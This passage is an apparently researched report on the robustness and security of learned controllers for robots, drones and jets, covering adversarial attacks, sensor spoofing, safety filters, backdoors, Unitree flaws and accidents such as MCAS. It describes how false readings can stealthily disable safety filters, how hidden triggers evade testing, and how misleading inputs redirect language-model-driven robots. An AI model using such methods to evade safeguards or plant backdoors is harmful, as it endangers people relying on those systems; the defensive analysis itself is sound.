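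People were little better than the standard tests at making the robot fall. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock over the same simulated robot. Using joysticks, they could push the robot and change its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and their attacks took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. The learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, even after the researchers limited it to five changes a second and withheld the joint measurements that the volunteers could not see. This is a reason for caution about the Guardrails flights, in which a human pilot tried to break the limits.

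The harder target was the policy from the Subterranean Challenge, which used a terrain map and had learned from a teacher with privileged information. The attacker could falsify the robot's estimated orientation by up to 3 degrees and alter its speed commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, or 0.5 radians per second for turning. In simulation, it could also push the feet with up to 15 newtons. Any two of these attacks together made the simulated robot fall, but no single one did.

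The team then tried the orientation errors and speed commands on a real ANYmal, on flat ground. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance, and the researchers stopped the test just before it hit the floor. With errors of up to 2 degrees, it stayed upright. Both results matched the simulator's predictions, so the real robot shared the weakness found in simulation.

An error of 3 degrees is not unusual, since motion capture showed that ANYmal's own state estimator was off by almost that much while the robot walked across an indoor floor. But ordinary errors do not follow the worst possible sequence or coincide with speed commands chosen to exploit them. An enemy who could arrange both would probably already have access to the robot's software or radio link. The experiment is therefore more useful for measuring how little it takes to topple the robot than for predicting how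 an enemy would do it.

The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot dog under a conventional controller, which planned its steps from equations of motion, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks either.

### What a failed re-attack proves

Shi and colleagues then used the attacker to improve the policy by continuing its training in simulation, with a 5 per cent chance that a robot would face the attacker instead of random disturbances. They then trained new attackers against the improved policy. Using orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, these attackers failed both in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed the robot. The robot followed its speed commands about as accurately as before, with changes of less than 0.01 metres per second on all four terrains tested.

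This is good evidence that the retraining removed a real weakness. But an attack can also fail because the attacker is poor, as happened in this study when the researchers rewarded an attacker for lowering the robot's ordinary training reward instead of for making it fall. That attacker made the robot walk badly but could not topple it, although the better-designed attacker could. A team that had tested the robot with only the weaker attacker would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

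Retraining can also move a weakness instead of removing it. In another simulation, the researchers deliberately left sideways pushes out of a policy's training. An attacker soon toppled the robot towards its left. After retraining, the policy resisted those pushes, but a new attacker toppled the robot to the right. The policy needed a second round of retraining to protect both sides. The mirror image of a known attack is obvious to check, but most gaps in a policy's training will be harder to guess.

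A failed re-attack shows only that one search method, with one reward and one set of allowed disturbances, found nothing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness, and their attackers never falsified the 208 height readings in the terrain map. The evidence would be stronger if several teams with an incentive to succeed trained new attackers using different rewards.

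Some researchers search for many kinds of failure instead of the single worst one. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) builds a collection of terrains that make a robot fail in different ways. Other researchers want a guarantee that does not depend on a search. In *ContractionPPO*, Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026) trained a quadruped's policy together with a stability certificate, which establishes that motions starting close together converge. They also tested the robot under strong disturbances, but the certificate covers only the simulated robot.

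### Attacks on humanoids

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, extended the method to the Unitree G1. They penalized their attacker slightly each time it interfered, so it learned to wait for a vulnerable moment. It left the simulated robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot stepped onto a staircase. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, explains that a smaller disturbance can topple a legged robot while one of its feet is in the air, because the remaining feet support the body over a smaller area.

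In simulation, a policy trained with ordinary domain randomisation succeeded in 94.4 per cent of runs under random disturbances and in none under attack, although the same limits applied to both kinds of disturbance. With training against the attacker, the success rate was 97.4 per cent under random disturbances and 95.7 per cent under attack. The paper does not make clear whether the attacker in the last test was newly trained against the finished policy. If it was not, the 95.7 per cent is weaker evidence than the result of the re-attack on ANYmal.

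The team also compared the two kinds of training on a real G1, with 20 trials on each terrain.

| Terrain | Successes after random disturbances | Successes after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Stairs | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Gravel | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Sand | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Grass | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The improvement is large, but nobody attacked the robot during testing. These trials show that practising against an attacker helps a robot walk on difficult ground.

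Attacks used in training must also be the right strength. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that overly strong attacks can make a task impossible, leaving the policy nothing to learn from, while weak ones teach it little. Zhang and colleagues found that attacking at every step made their policy so cautious that it walked worse than an ordinary one when nothing disturbed it.

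Many new controllers still undergo only fixed tests. The quadruped controller in *SafeMind* (2026) had no failures in 200 runs of each of four tests: a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of grip, a 0.3-second loss of perception and a 10-centimetre drop. Other safety filters failed in 3 to 8 per cent of runs, so the tests were not trivial. The ETH robot had also passed its standard tests without a failure, but a learned attacker then toppled it every time.

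In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents took turns revising attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. One defence rejected large false tilt readings, and a later attack kept its false rotation readings below that defence's threshold. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the robot from reaching its goal. When the researchers ran those attacks against defences, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs.

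The other ten attacks had done no harm by themselves, but the robot reached its goal in only 14 of the 30 corresponding runs with a defence active. It always reached the goal when a defence ran without an attack. The most likely explanation is that some defences reacted badly to attacks that would have been harmless without them.

### Opponents that win by behaving oddly

An opponent can also cause a policy to make mistakes just by behaving in certain ways, without touching the machine or its sensors. Researchers call a policy trained to do this an adversarial policy.

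*Adversarial Policies* (2019) demonstrated the effect with simulated humanoids. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in postures that disrupted the runner's control, and it reliably beat most of the policies it had trained against. Most of those policies coped with unfamiliar behaviour that had not been optimised against them, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to defeat them. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the ring.

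*SUB-PLAY* (2024) attributes the problem to self-play, in which a policy learns by competing with copies of itself. Training stops before the policy reaches an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, although self-play could in principle lead to one. In the board game Go, adversarial policies won more than 77 per cent of games against programs that outperform human champions. These policies had learned the weaknesses of one opponent but very little Go, so they lost to ordinary amateurs.

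Under the AlphaDogfight rules, an opponent could win without firing by flying a path that drew the agent into a dive through the hard deck. Training against a league of varied opponents, as Heron did, makes such a weakness less likely, and a hard-coded altitude floor would prevent this particular trick. Nobody appears to have published an adversarial policy that beat a real aircraft, and the ANYmal test is the closest physical equivalent. Training such a policy takes many practice fights against the victim or a good copy of it, but an attacker could get the copy from a captured drone.

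### False positions, motions and images

Spoofing a satellite receiver means sending it false signals so that it calculates the wrong position. Jamming, which only blocks the signals, is easier to notice. The best-known suspected case of spoofing is the loss of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in Iran in 2011. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) says only that the GPS signal "was believed to be maliciously manipulated".

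*Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a similar attack. False satellite signals make a drone's altitude reading too high, so the drone descends to correct the error and eventually lands. The proposed defence compares the reported altitude with the altitude that the drone's recent commands should have produced. If the two disagree, the software replaces the satellite altitude with a prediction from a physical model, and the drone climbs back. The prediction gets less accurate over time, so the drone soon needs a trustworthy measurement.

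Slow attacks are harder to detect. If false satellite signals shift the aircraft's position at the rate of ordinary inertial drift, about 0.41 metres a second, comparing satellite and inertial navigation cannot distinguish the attack from the drift. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) instead monitors the learned controller's estimates of future reward. A sudden change in the pattern of these estimates revealed slow attacks that checks on the raw readings missed.

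Drones in a swarm can check their positions against each other, but this fails if an attacker shifts every reported position by the same amount, because the distances between the drones do not change. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines this weakness and proposes absolute anchors as a defence. A recognised landmark, for example, gives a position that does not depend on the other drones.

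Tan and colleagues cite research in which sound waves altered the readings of inertial sensors, even though these sensors receive no outside signal. The accelerometer crashes at the Abu Dhabi drone race involved no attack, but they suggest what such an attack could do. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Tex3D, an attack through the camera that optimises an object's surface pattern to mislead a vision-language-action model. The attack requires an object within the robot's view but no access to the robot.

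An attacker may not need a copy of the policy to choose effective false readings. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 20 recordings of a controller behaving safely, and practice in a similar simulator, to estimate which limits the controller was respecting and how to make it break them. One simulated drone normally stayed within its corridor and speed limit, but under the strongest attack it broke a limit on about 256 of every 300 time steps. Its task score stayed high, so an operator who monitored only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

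The team repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot left an indoor track in 17 of 19 runs, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random errors of the same size. The team altered the image data inside the robot's software, so the result does not show that a pattern held in front of the camera would have the same effect.

Their tests of defences support the caution about re-attacks. On a simulated car, adversarial training cut the average number of violations under random errors from 48 per run to 15 or fewer, but under the new attack it reduced them only from 97 to between 65 and 72. On the drone task, it raised violations from 66 to between 108 and 259. A different method, which trains the policy to give similar commands for similar readings, cut violations on every task but roughly halved the drone's score when nobody was attacking.

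### When the safety filter uses the same false reading

If a safety filter uses the same state estimate as the policy, an enemy can defeat both with one false reading, because the filter then applies its correct equations to the wrong state.

The jet needs 278 metres to level out from a 30-degree dive with a 4 g pull. If false signals add 300 metres to its reported altitude, the filter begins the pull-out when the reported altitude is 278 metres above the floor, but the jet is already 22 metres below it. The jet then levels out 300 metres below the floor. Throughout the manoeuvre, the filter calculates that the jet has not gone below the floor.

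A filter can also cause a violation that would not have happened without it. The Guardrails floor is 18,700 feet and the ceiling is 22,700 feet. If a jet with these limits were flying level at 20,000 feet and its reported altitude were 5,000 feet too high, the filter would enforce the hard constraint as designed and push the jet down until its reported altitude was 22,700 feet. Its true altitude would then be 17,700 feet, 1,000 feet below the floor.

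*Stealthy Deactivation of Safety Filters* (2024) describes mathematically the general form of an attack that uses false measurements to move the state estimate towards the middle of the safe set, where a barrier filter allows almost any command. The paper demonstrates the attack on a simple simulated system with a position and a velocity, and proposes a detector for the bias that the attack produces.

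Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a real quadrotor. A barrier filter had to keep the drone within a square 6 metres wide. The researchers falsified one of two position readings by fixing it at a constant, adding random noise, scaling it down, or shifting it by 1.5 metres. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in every case except random noise.

The replacement filter computes every state that could explain the recent measurements and commands if at most one sensor were giving false readings. It allows a command only if it would be safe in all of those states, without having to identify which readings are true. The ordinary filter checks safety only at a single estimated state. The set of plausible states also allows for ordinary measurement noise up to a stated limit. With the new filter, the drone stayed inside the square under all four attacks.

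The protection reduces the space in which the drone can move. Suppose one reading gives the true position x and the other gives x + 1.5, and the limits are −3 and 3 metres. Both readings must stay within the limits, so x can go no higher than 1.5. The drone loses a quarter of the width of its square, and in the experiment it kept further from that side. A shift of more than 6 metres would leave no position where both readings are within the limits. Tan and colleagues' drone stops and hovers when the filter finds no safe command, but a jet cannot. Even with a drone, an enemy might still be able to stop the mission without causing a crash.

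The problem was also easier in the experiment than it would be on a real aircraft. The second position reading was an exact copy of the first until the researchers began the attack by altering it, whereas real sensors always disagree slightly. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to a wider range of machines, but the guarantee still depends on how many sensors an enemy can corrupt at once.

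Designers can instead give the filter its own sensors. These need to work on a different physical principle, because two satellite receivers on one aircraft can both accept the same false signal. A radar altimeter measures height above the ground directly and would expose a false satellite altitude. However, it adds weight and cost, and it emits radio waves that an enemy may detect.

A simpler remedy is an error margin. To allow for an altitude error of 100 metres, engineers can raise the floor by 100 metres, which means the jet can never use the space below it. But no fixed margin covers every attack, because the error an enemy's false signal can cause has no natural maximum.

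Consistency checks can limit the error that the margin must cover, because a large or sudden error triggers an alarm and only the errors that would escape notice remain. *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) describes the same trade-off for falsified motor commands: hidden attacks can last longer but do less damage at a time than obvious ones, which give operators a chance to respond. In the example above, a slow attack on navigation increases the necessary margin by 0.41 metres a second, so the margin protects the aircraft only until the next reliable position fix.

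### Behaviour hidden during training

An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, so that the finished policy behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, then does what the attacker chose. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) used everyday workplace objects as triggers. A compromised policy completed up to ten of ten sorting or packing runs when no trigger was present. When the trigger appeared, the arm carried out the attacker's movement, such as dropping a screw while lifting it, in up to ten of ten runs.

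An attacker may need little access to plant a backdoor. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), the attacker targets a physical mobile robot and can change only a small share of the training images. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) puts the backdoor in the simulator, without reading or altering the rewards. The backdoor carried over to a real robot with a depth camera, which accelerated forward and almost stopped turning when the trigger was present. Teams often download simulators and training code from other organisations, so this route deserves attention even when nobody outside the team can reach the robot.

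A trigger can be invisible. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) used the position and goal of a simulated wheeled robot as the trigger. A military controller with a similar trigger might behave perfectly on every test range and fail only in one region. Successful flights elsewhere would not reveal the trigger, however many there were, and domain randomisation would help only if it happened to include it.

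Hard constraints are most useful against deliberate attacks, because the proof for a safety filter covers a compromised policy as well as an incompetent one. However, a compromised drone could still fly away from its target while staying above its altitude floor and inside its boundary. Verification tools could also help find a backdoor in small networks without camera inputs.

### Security flaws in commercial legged robots

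An intruder who controls the robot's computer does not need to deceive the policy. Since September 2025, researchers have disclosed several serious flaws in robots from Unitree, a Chinese company that made many of the robots used in the experiments described so far.

| Disclosed | Robots | What the flaw allows |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Go2 and B2 quadrupeds, G1 and H1 humanoids | Complete control from within Bluetooth range |
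| February 2026 | Go2, in certain software versions | Someone on the same network can plant a program |
| February 2026 | All models then on sale | Altered software updates can pass as genuine |
| August 2026 | G1 EDU humanoid | Complete control by two routes, one of which reaches the computer that controls walking |

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found the 2025 flaw and named it UniPwn. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, an infected robot could automatically find and take over others nearby. Red Hot Cyber reported that the researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and went public after the company stopped replying in July.

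NVD's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), an entry in the American government's vulnerability database, traces the Go2 flaw to a missing identity check on messages inside the robot's network. AHA!, the group that published the software-update flaw, did not notify Unitree beforehand, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. According to the group's advisory, *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), police and military users in the United States and Europe operate these robots.

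Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid robot in August 2026. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that any software release fixed them. An attack using one of the flaws can spread between robots, but Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* notes that Laflamme tested this on only two machines in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a large fleet.

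These flaws are in ordinary communication and update software, so a robot with a hand-written controller could have all of them too. They matter for learned control because every safety argument depends on the tested policy and the proven filter being the programs actually running. An intruder who controls the computer that controls walking could replace both, along with any emergency stop that runs there. Robots that take orders through a language model are also vulnerable to misleading text or images, which can make the model issue commands the operator never intended.

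Engineers can reduce the danger by requiring proof of identity for every command and a digital signature on every update. They can also put the safety filter on a separate computer that the robot's radios cannot reach, and connect the motors so that they accept commands only from the filter. The separate computer adds weight and uses power, and urgent corrections take longer because someone may have to visit each robot to install them.

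## Systems in service and their accidents

The US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a hard-coded safety layer, on its fighters since 2014, and it has a good record. It takes control of a jet that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. Humans were flying the jets it saved, so the saves are evidence about this kind of safety layer and not about learned controllers.

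### How Auto GCAS decides to act

Pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out under g-forces or lost their sense of which way is up. Fabara counts 34 such crashes of Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Engineers had fitted six warning systems to the F-16 without changing its accident rate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and alert pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

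Auto GCAS therefore acts without waiting for the pilot. It takes the jet's position from GPS, looks up the surrounding terrain in a stored digital map, and predicts the path of an automatic recovery, which is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the recovery begins when the predicted path touches the terrain profile. This is a switching design like Simplex, with the pilot as the advanced controller and the automatic recovery as the backup. By the pull-out formula given earlier, a jet in a 30-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses about 210 metres during a wings-level 5 g pull, plus another 125 metres for every second it first spends rolling upright.

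*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the designers' three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collision avoidance last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and would soon do so if it interfered with their flying.

To find out what pilots would count as interference, the engineers had pilots fly at terrain in different conditions and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The results gave a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last moment a recovery can still clear the ground.

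Earlier efforts had measured the nuisance threshold as a height above the ground, but no fixed height suits every dive. At 250 metres per second, an aircraft loses 125 metres of height each second in a 30-degree dive but only 22 metres in a five-degree dive. A fixed buffer of 125 metres would give one second's warning in the steep dive but act almost five seconds too early in the shallow one.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the test team flew 141 hours and made about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the Air Force put the system into service. Even if every recovery worked, that number alone would rule out only failure rates above about one in 530 recoveries. The tests still provide far more evidence than the 14 test points of the Guardrails flights.

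Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms contributed most to their trust in the system. That helps to explain why pilots leave it on, but neither the interviews nor the published counts of saves give a rate of false activations in squadron service. False alarms are hard to avoid, as tests of another ground-collision system showed. It prevented 98.5 per cent of crashes in simulation, but when analysts ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30 per cent of them, especially near airports.

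### The saves, and the crashes outside the count

Published totals of the aircraft and pilots saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* gives 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The two higher totals are undated, and the figures probably differ because the pages were last updated at different times.

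In one save, a student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out during a hard manoeuvre. His F-16 dived towards the ground until Auto GCAS rolled it upright and began to pull up. The student came round during the recovery and pulled up too. No test programme could responsibly stage such an emergency with an unconscious pilot, so cases like this are the most valuable part of the record.

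The figure of 13 pilots saved is correct only if all of them would otherwise have died. The 34 accidents from 1992 to 2004 killed 24 people, and at that rate 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine. The difference may be smaller, because the system tends to act when pilots are unconscious or disoriented and so unlikely to eject. The case for the system does not depend on the exact number, since it also saved the aircraft.

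The often-quoted 98 per cent reliability of Auto GCAS is a design figure, the share of past ground collisions that it should have been able to prevent. Its 12 saves cannot confirm that figure, because even 12 successes in 12 emergencies would rule out only success rates below about 78 per cent, and a list of saves omits failures. A better check is to compare the saves with the earlier crash rate. F-16s used to have about 2.6 ground collisions a year, and the system made about 1.7 saves a year up to July 2020, while installed on only part of the fleet. These rates are close enough to suggest that it was preventing most of the crashes it was designed to prevent.

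According to Air Force Reserve Command, test pilot Major Aaron George and photographer Judson Brohmer died in 2001 when their F-16, which did not have Auto GCAS, hit the ground. Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. The laboratory has developed a combined system that also avoids other aircraft, but it still lacked a suitable radio link for sharing positions between jets when the laboratory described the project.

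Reliance on GPS also limits Auto GCAS. In December 2020, an F-16 crashed in Michigan, killing its pilot, a member of the Wisconsin Air National Guard. Air Force investigators concluded that he had become disoriented while dealing with a lost GPS signal at night in bad weather. Auto GCAS is meant to prevent this type of accident, but because it uses GPS to locate the ground, it may be least able to help when the signal is lost, whether by accident or through enemy action.

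The record might not carry over to a learned pilot, which could place different demands on the same pull-up. Lyons and colleagues warn that people who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, which would violate the design assumption that they fly as they did before. A learned agent whose training did not penalize triggering a recovery might go further and dive to the limit on every pass, like the simulated agents that relied on their filters to keep them within their speed limits. The system, which has worked in a dozen rare emergencies, would then have to work many times a day.

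### Drone wingmen

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that autumn. In February 2026, General Atomics announced a flight of more than four hours in which a person on the ground sent mission-level commands and Collins Aerospace software carried them out. *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software* (Taylor) describes the flight based on General Atomics' statement.

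Both companies won production contracts in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. In October, the Air Force announced that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave broad orders while the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, in a planned fleet of 1,000. By the start of December, a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay at a virtual target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

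These aircraft have at least two layers of software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that "flight autonomy" handles the basics of flying and includes the autopilot. Above it, "mission autonomy" chooses manoeuvres to carry out a human operator's directions. Collins supplied the mission software for the YFQ-42A and Shield AI for the YFQ-44A, according to AviationPros' *An MQ-20 Drone Just Teamed Up with an F-22* (2026).

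Reporters often call the mission layer an "AI pilot", a term that could equally describe software trained by reinforcement learning, a set of rules, planning algorithms or a mixture. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* notes that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres flown in October nor any details of the autonomy software.

Tests on other aircraft give reason to suspect that CCAs use some learned control. Shield AI flew agents on the X-62A, and in 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory flew machine-learned software on an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A. *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Air Force and DARPA are also testing AI agents on F-16s with pilots aboard, partly to support the wingman programme. But these tests don't show what flies a production aircraft, and public information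 doesn't establish how much of a CCA's motion is learned, if any.

### Robot dogs and humanoids in military hands

Armed forces have used legged robots mainly as mobile cameras. Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida has used four-legged Vision 60 robots, made by Ghost Robotics, to patrol its perimeter since 2021. Legged robots also suit bomb disposal, where they can take risks in place of a technician. In 2025, Britain's defence laboratory announced trials in which robot dogs with arms opened doors, climbed stairs and dealt with explosive devices. A stumble is more dangerous in bomb disposal than on patrol because the robot may fall on the device.

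Several countries have also tried arming legged robots. Military.com reported that in 2024 the US Army sent a Vision 60 with a rifle on a rotating mount to a test range in Saudi Arabia to see whether it could shoot down drones. Officials have confirmed that trial. The same year, Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. The footage is of a staged drill and proves only that the robot fired and stayed upright while being filmed.

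Firing a gun also pushes back on the robot that carries it. A typical rifle bullet weighs 4 grams and leaves the barrel at about 900 metres per second, which gives the robot a backward impulse of 3.6 newton-seconds. At 12 rounds a second, the bullets alone produce an average force of 43 newtons. By comparison, the learned attacker that toppled ETH Zurich's simulated robot could use up to 100 newtons along each axis. Recoil is steadier and easier to predict than an attacker's push, but it may come while the robot has one foot in the air on loose ground. A useful trial would report falls as well as hits, but the public accounts of these trials do not give both.

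Ukrainian soldiers tried British-supplied robot dogs near the front in 2024, mostly to look into trenches and buildings. Wheeled and tracked robots do far more of Ukraine's ground work because they carry heavier loads and do not fall over when they lose power. Humanoids are at an earlier stage. The American company Foundation says it sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine in early 2026, but the maker's own account of two machines is too little evidence to establish a service record.

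It is hard to tell how much of this walking is learned. A robot dog controlled by a neural network looks much the same from outside as one controlled by equations of motion. The laboratories described earlier published their training methods, but military users generally publish only a photograph and a statement.

### Drones in Ukraine that steer the last stretch

The largest record of small machines steering themselves against a real opponent comes from Ukraine. Ukrainian pilots fly most attack drones by radio through a video link, which Russian jammers often break close to the target. Ukrainian and foreign companies therefore sell small computers that take over for the last few hundred metres. The pilot selects a target on the screen, the computer follows it in the camera image, and the drone flies towards it even if the link fails.

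At 30 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in about 17 seconds. A vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second moves about 170 metres in that time, so a drone that merely held its course would miss. The steering rule can nevertheless be very simple. In a classic method called proportional navigation, the machine turns in proportion to how fast the direction to the target is rotating:

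turn rate = N × rotation rate of the line to the target

N is a fixed number, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the drone and target are on course to collide, and the rule does not change the drone's path.

In a system of this kind, a neural network may find the target in the image while a hand-written steering rule and an ordinary autopilot fly the drone. Only the perception is learned. If the tracker jumps from a truck to a bush, the steering rule will fly the drone accurately into the bush, and no proof about the rule would reveal a problem.

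The available success rates are high but poorly documented. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. If that is right, a unit that used five to ten drones for each hit now needs one or two. In 2024, an official of Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology agency, told Reuters that such drones could achieve a rate of about 80 per cent. Neither figure was published with the number of flights, the weather conditions or the types of target.

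The company Auterion announced in 2025 that it would supply 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. The order suggests that buyers find the kits useful, but it does not show how often they work. Even a hit rate would measure effectiveness rather than how well the drone flies, since a drone can fly perfectly well and hit the wrong vehicle.

### The loss of a YFQ-42A

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from a company airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) reported that a joint review by the company and the Air Force had traced the accident to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". Flights resumed with corrected software in May, almost seven weeks after the crash.

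The company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble (2026) in an interview, *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a newly designed autopilot for hard manoeuvring, of a type called non-linear inversion. This type of autopilot contains a model of the aircraft, like the equation dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u on which barrier functions depend, and solves it for the command u that should produce the desired motion. The method works well when the model is right, but an error in the model directly causes an error in the command.

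General Atomics has not said how large the errors were. If, for example, the software used a weight that was 10 per cent too high to calculate the lift for a 4 g pull, the aircraft would pull 4.4 g until feedback from its sensors corrected the command. An error in the centre of gravity can be worse. The tendency of a stable aircraft to return to steady flight depends on the distance between its centre of gravity and the point where changes in lift act. If the software uses a distance of 30 centimetres when the real distance is 20, the aircraft has a third less natural stability than the autopilot is set for.

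Nothing published suggests that learning played a part. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software, and Alexander described it in terms of conventional control and programmed limits. The accident still matters for learned control because hand-written code destroyed the aircraft, and designs that surround a learned policy with such code rely on it being the trustworthy part.

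General Atomics' standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours on slower drones, but that experience did not help with the new one, which had made only about 43 flights. If the crash was one of those 43, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the loss rate runs from about one flight in 840 to one in 9. The Air Force presented the accident as a reasonable consequence of moving quickly. Its head of fighter programmes, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, told Breaking Defense that the response justified a policy of accepting risk in testing "instead of operational risk". That policy is fair for an uncrewed prototype over a desert, but only if testing finds the serious faults before squadrons receive the aircraft.

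### The 737 MAX and one faulty sensor

The best-known accidents caused by a hard-coded automatic function, those of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, would have happened even with a correct model. The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a function called MCAS to counteract this. When the measured angle was too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

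On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to a stall that was not happening and pushed the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up, but MCAS pushed it down again a few seconds later, and this cycle repeated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too weak, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people aboard. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after switching off the motor that moves the tail.

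Indonesia's investigators found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. They also blamed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its absence from the pilots' manuals. On 10 March 2019, a sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees soon after take-off. MCAS again pushed the nose down, and 157 people died. Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the American safety board thought a bird had probably hit it. The dispute hardly matters for the design of MCAS, since a safe function has to tolerate either cause.

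MCAS did not use learning. Its code worked as intended, but on a false measurement, as an altitude filter does when it receives a false altitude. Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup and assumed they would recognise the problem and react within seconds. But a congressional inquiry found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

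Boeing also expanded the function during development. The first version moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees and acted only when a second measurement, the load factor, was high as well. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, removed the load-factor condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A safety argument for the first version did not cover the later one, even though the function's name and purpose were unchanged.

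Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they disagree by more than a few degrees. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Comparing two sensors does not reveal which reading is false, but an airliner can fly without MCAS, so switching it off is a safe response. A jet with a learned controller may not be able to fly safely without its altitude filter. If the filter shuts down whenever two sensors disagree, an enemy can disable it by falsifying one reading.

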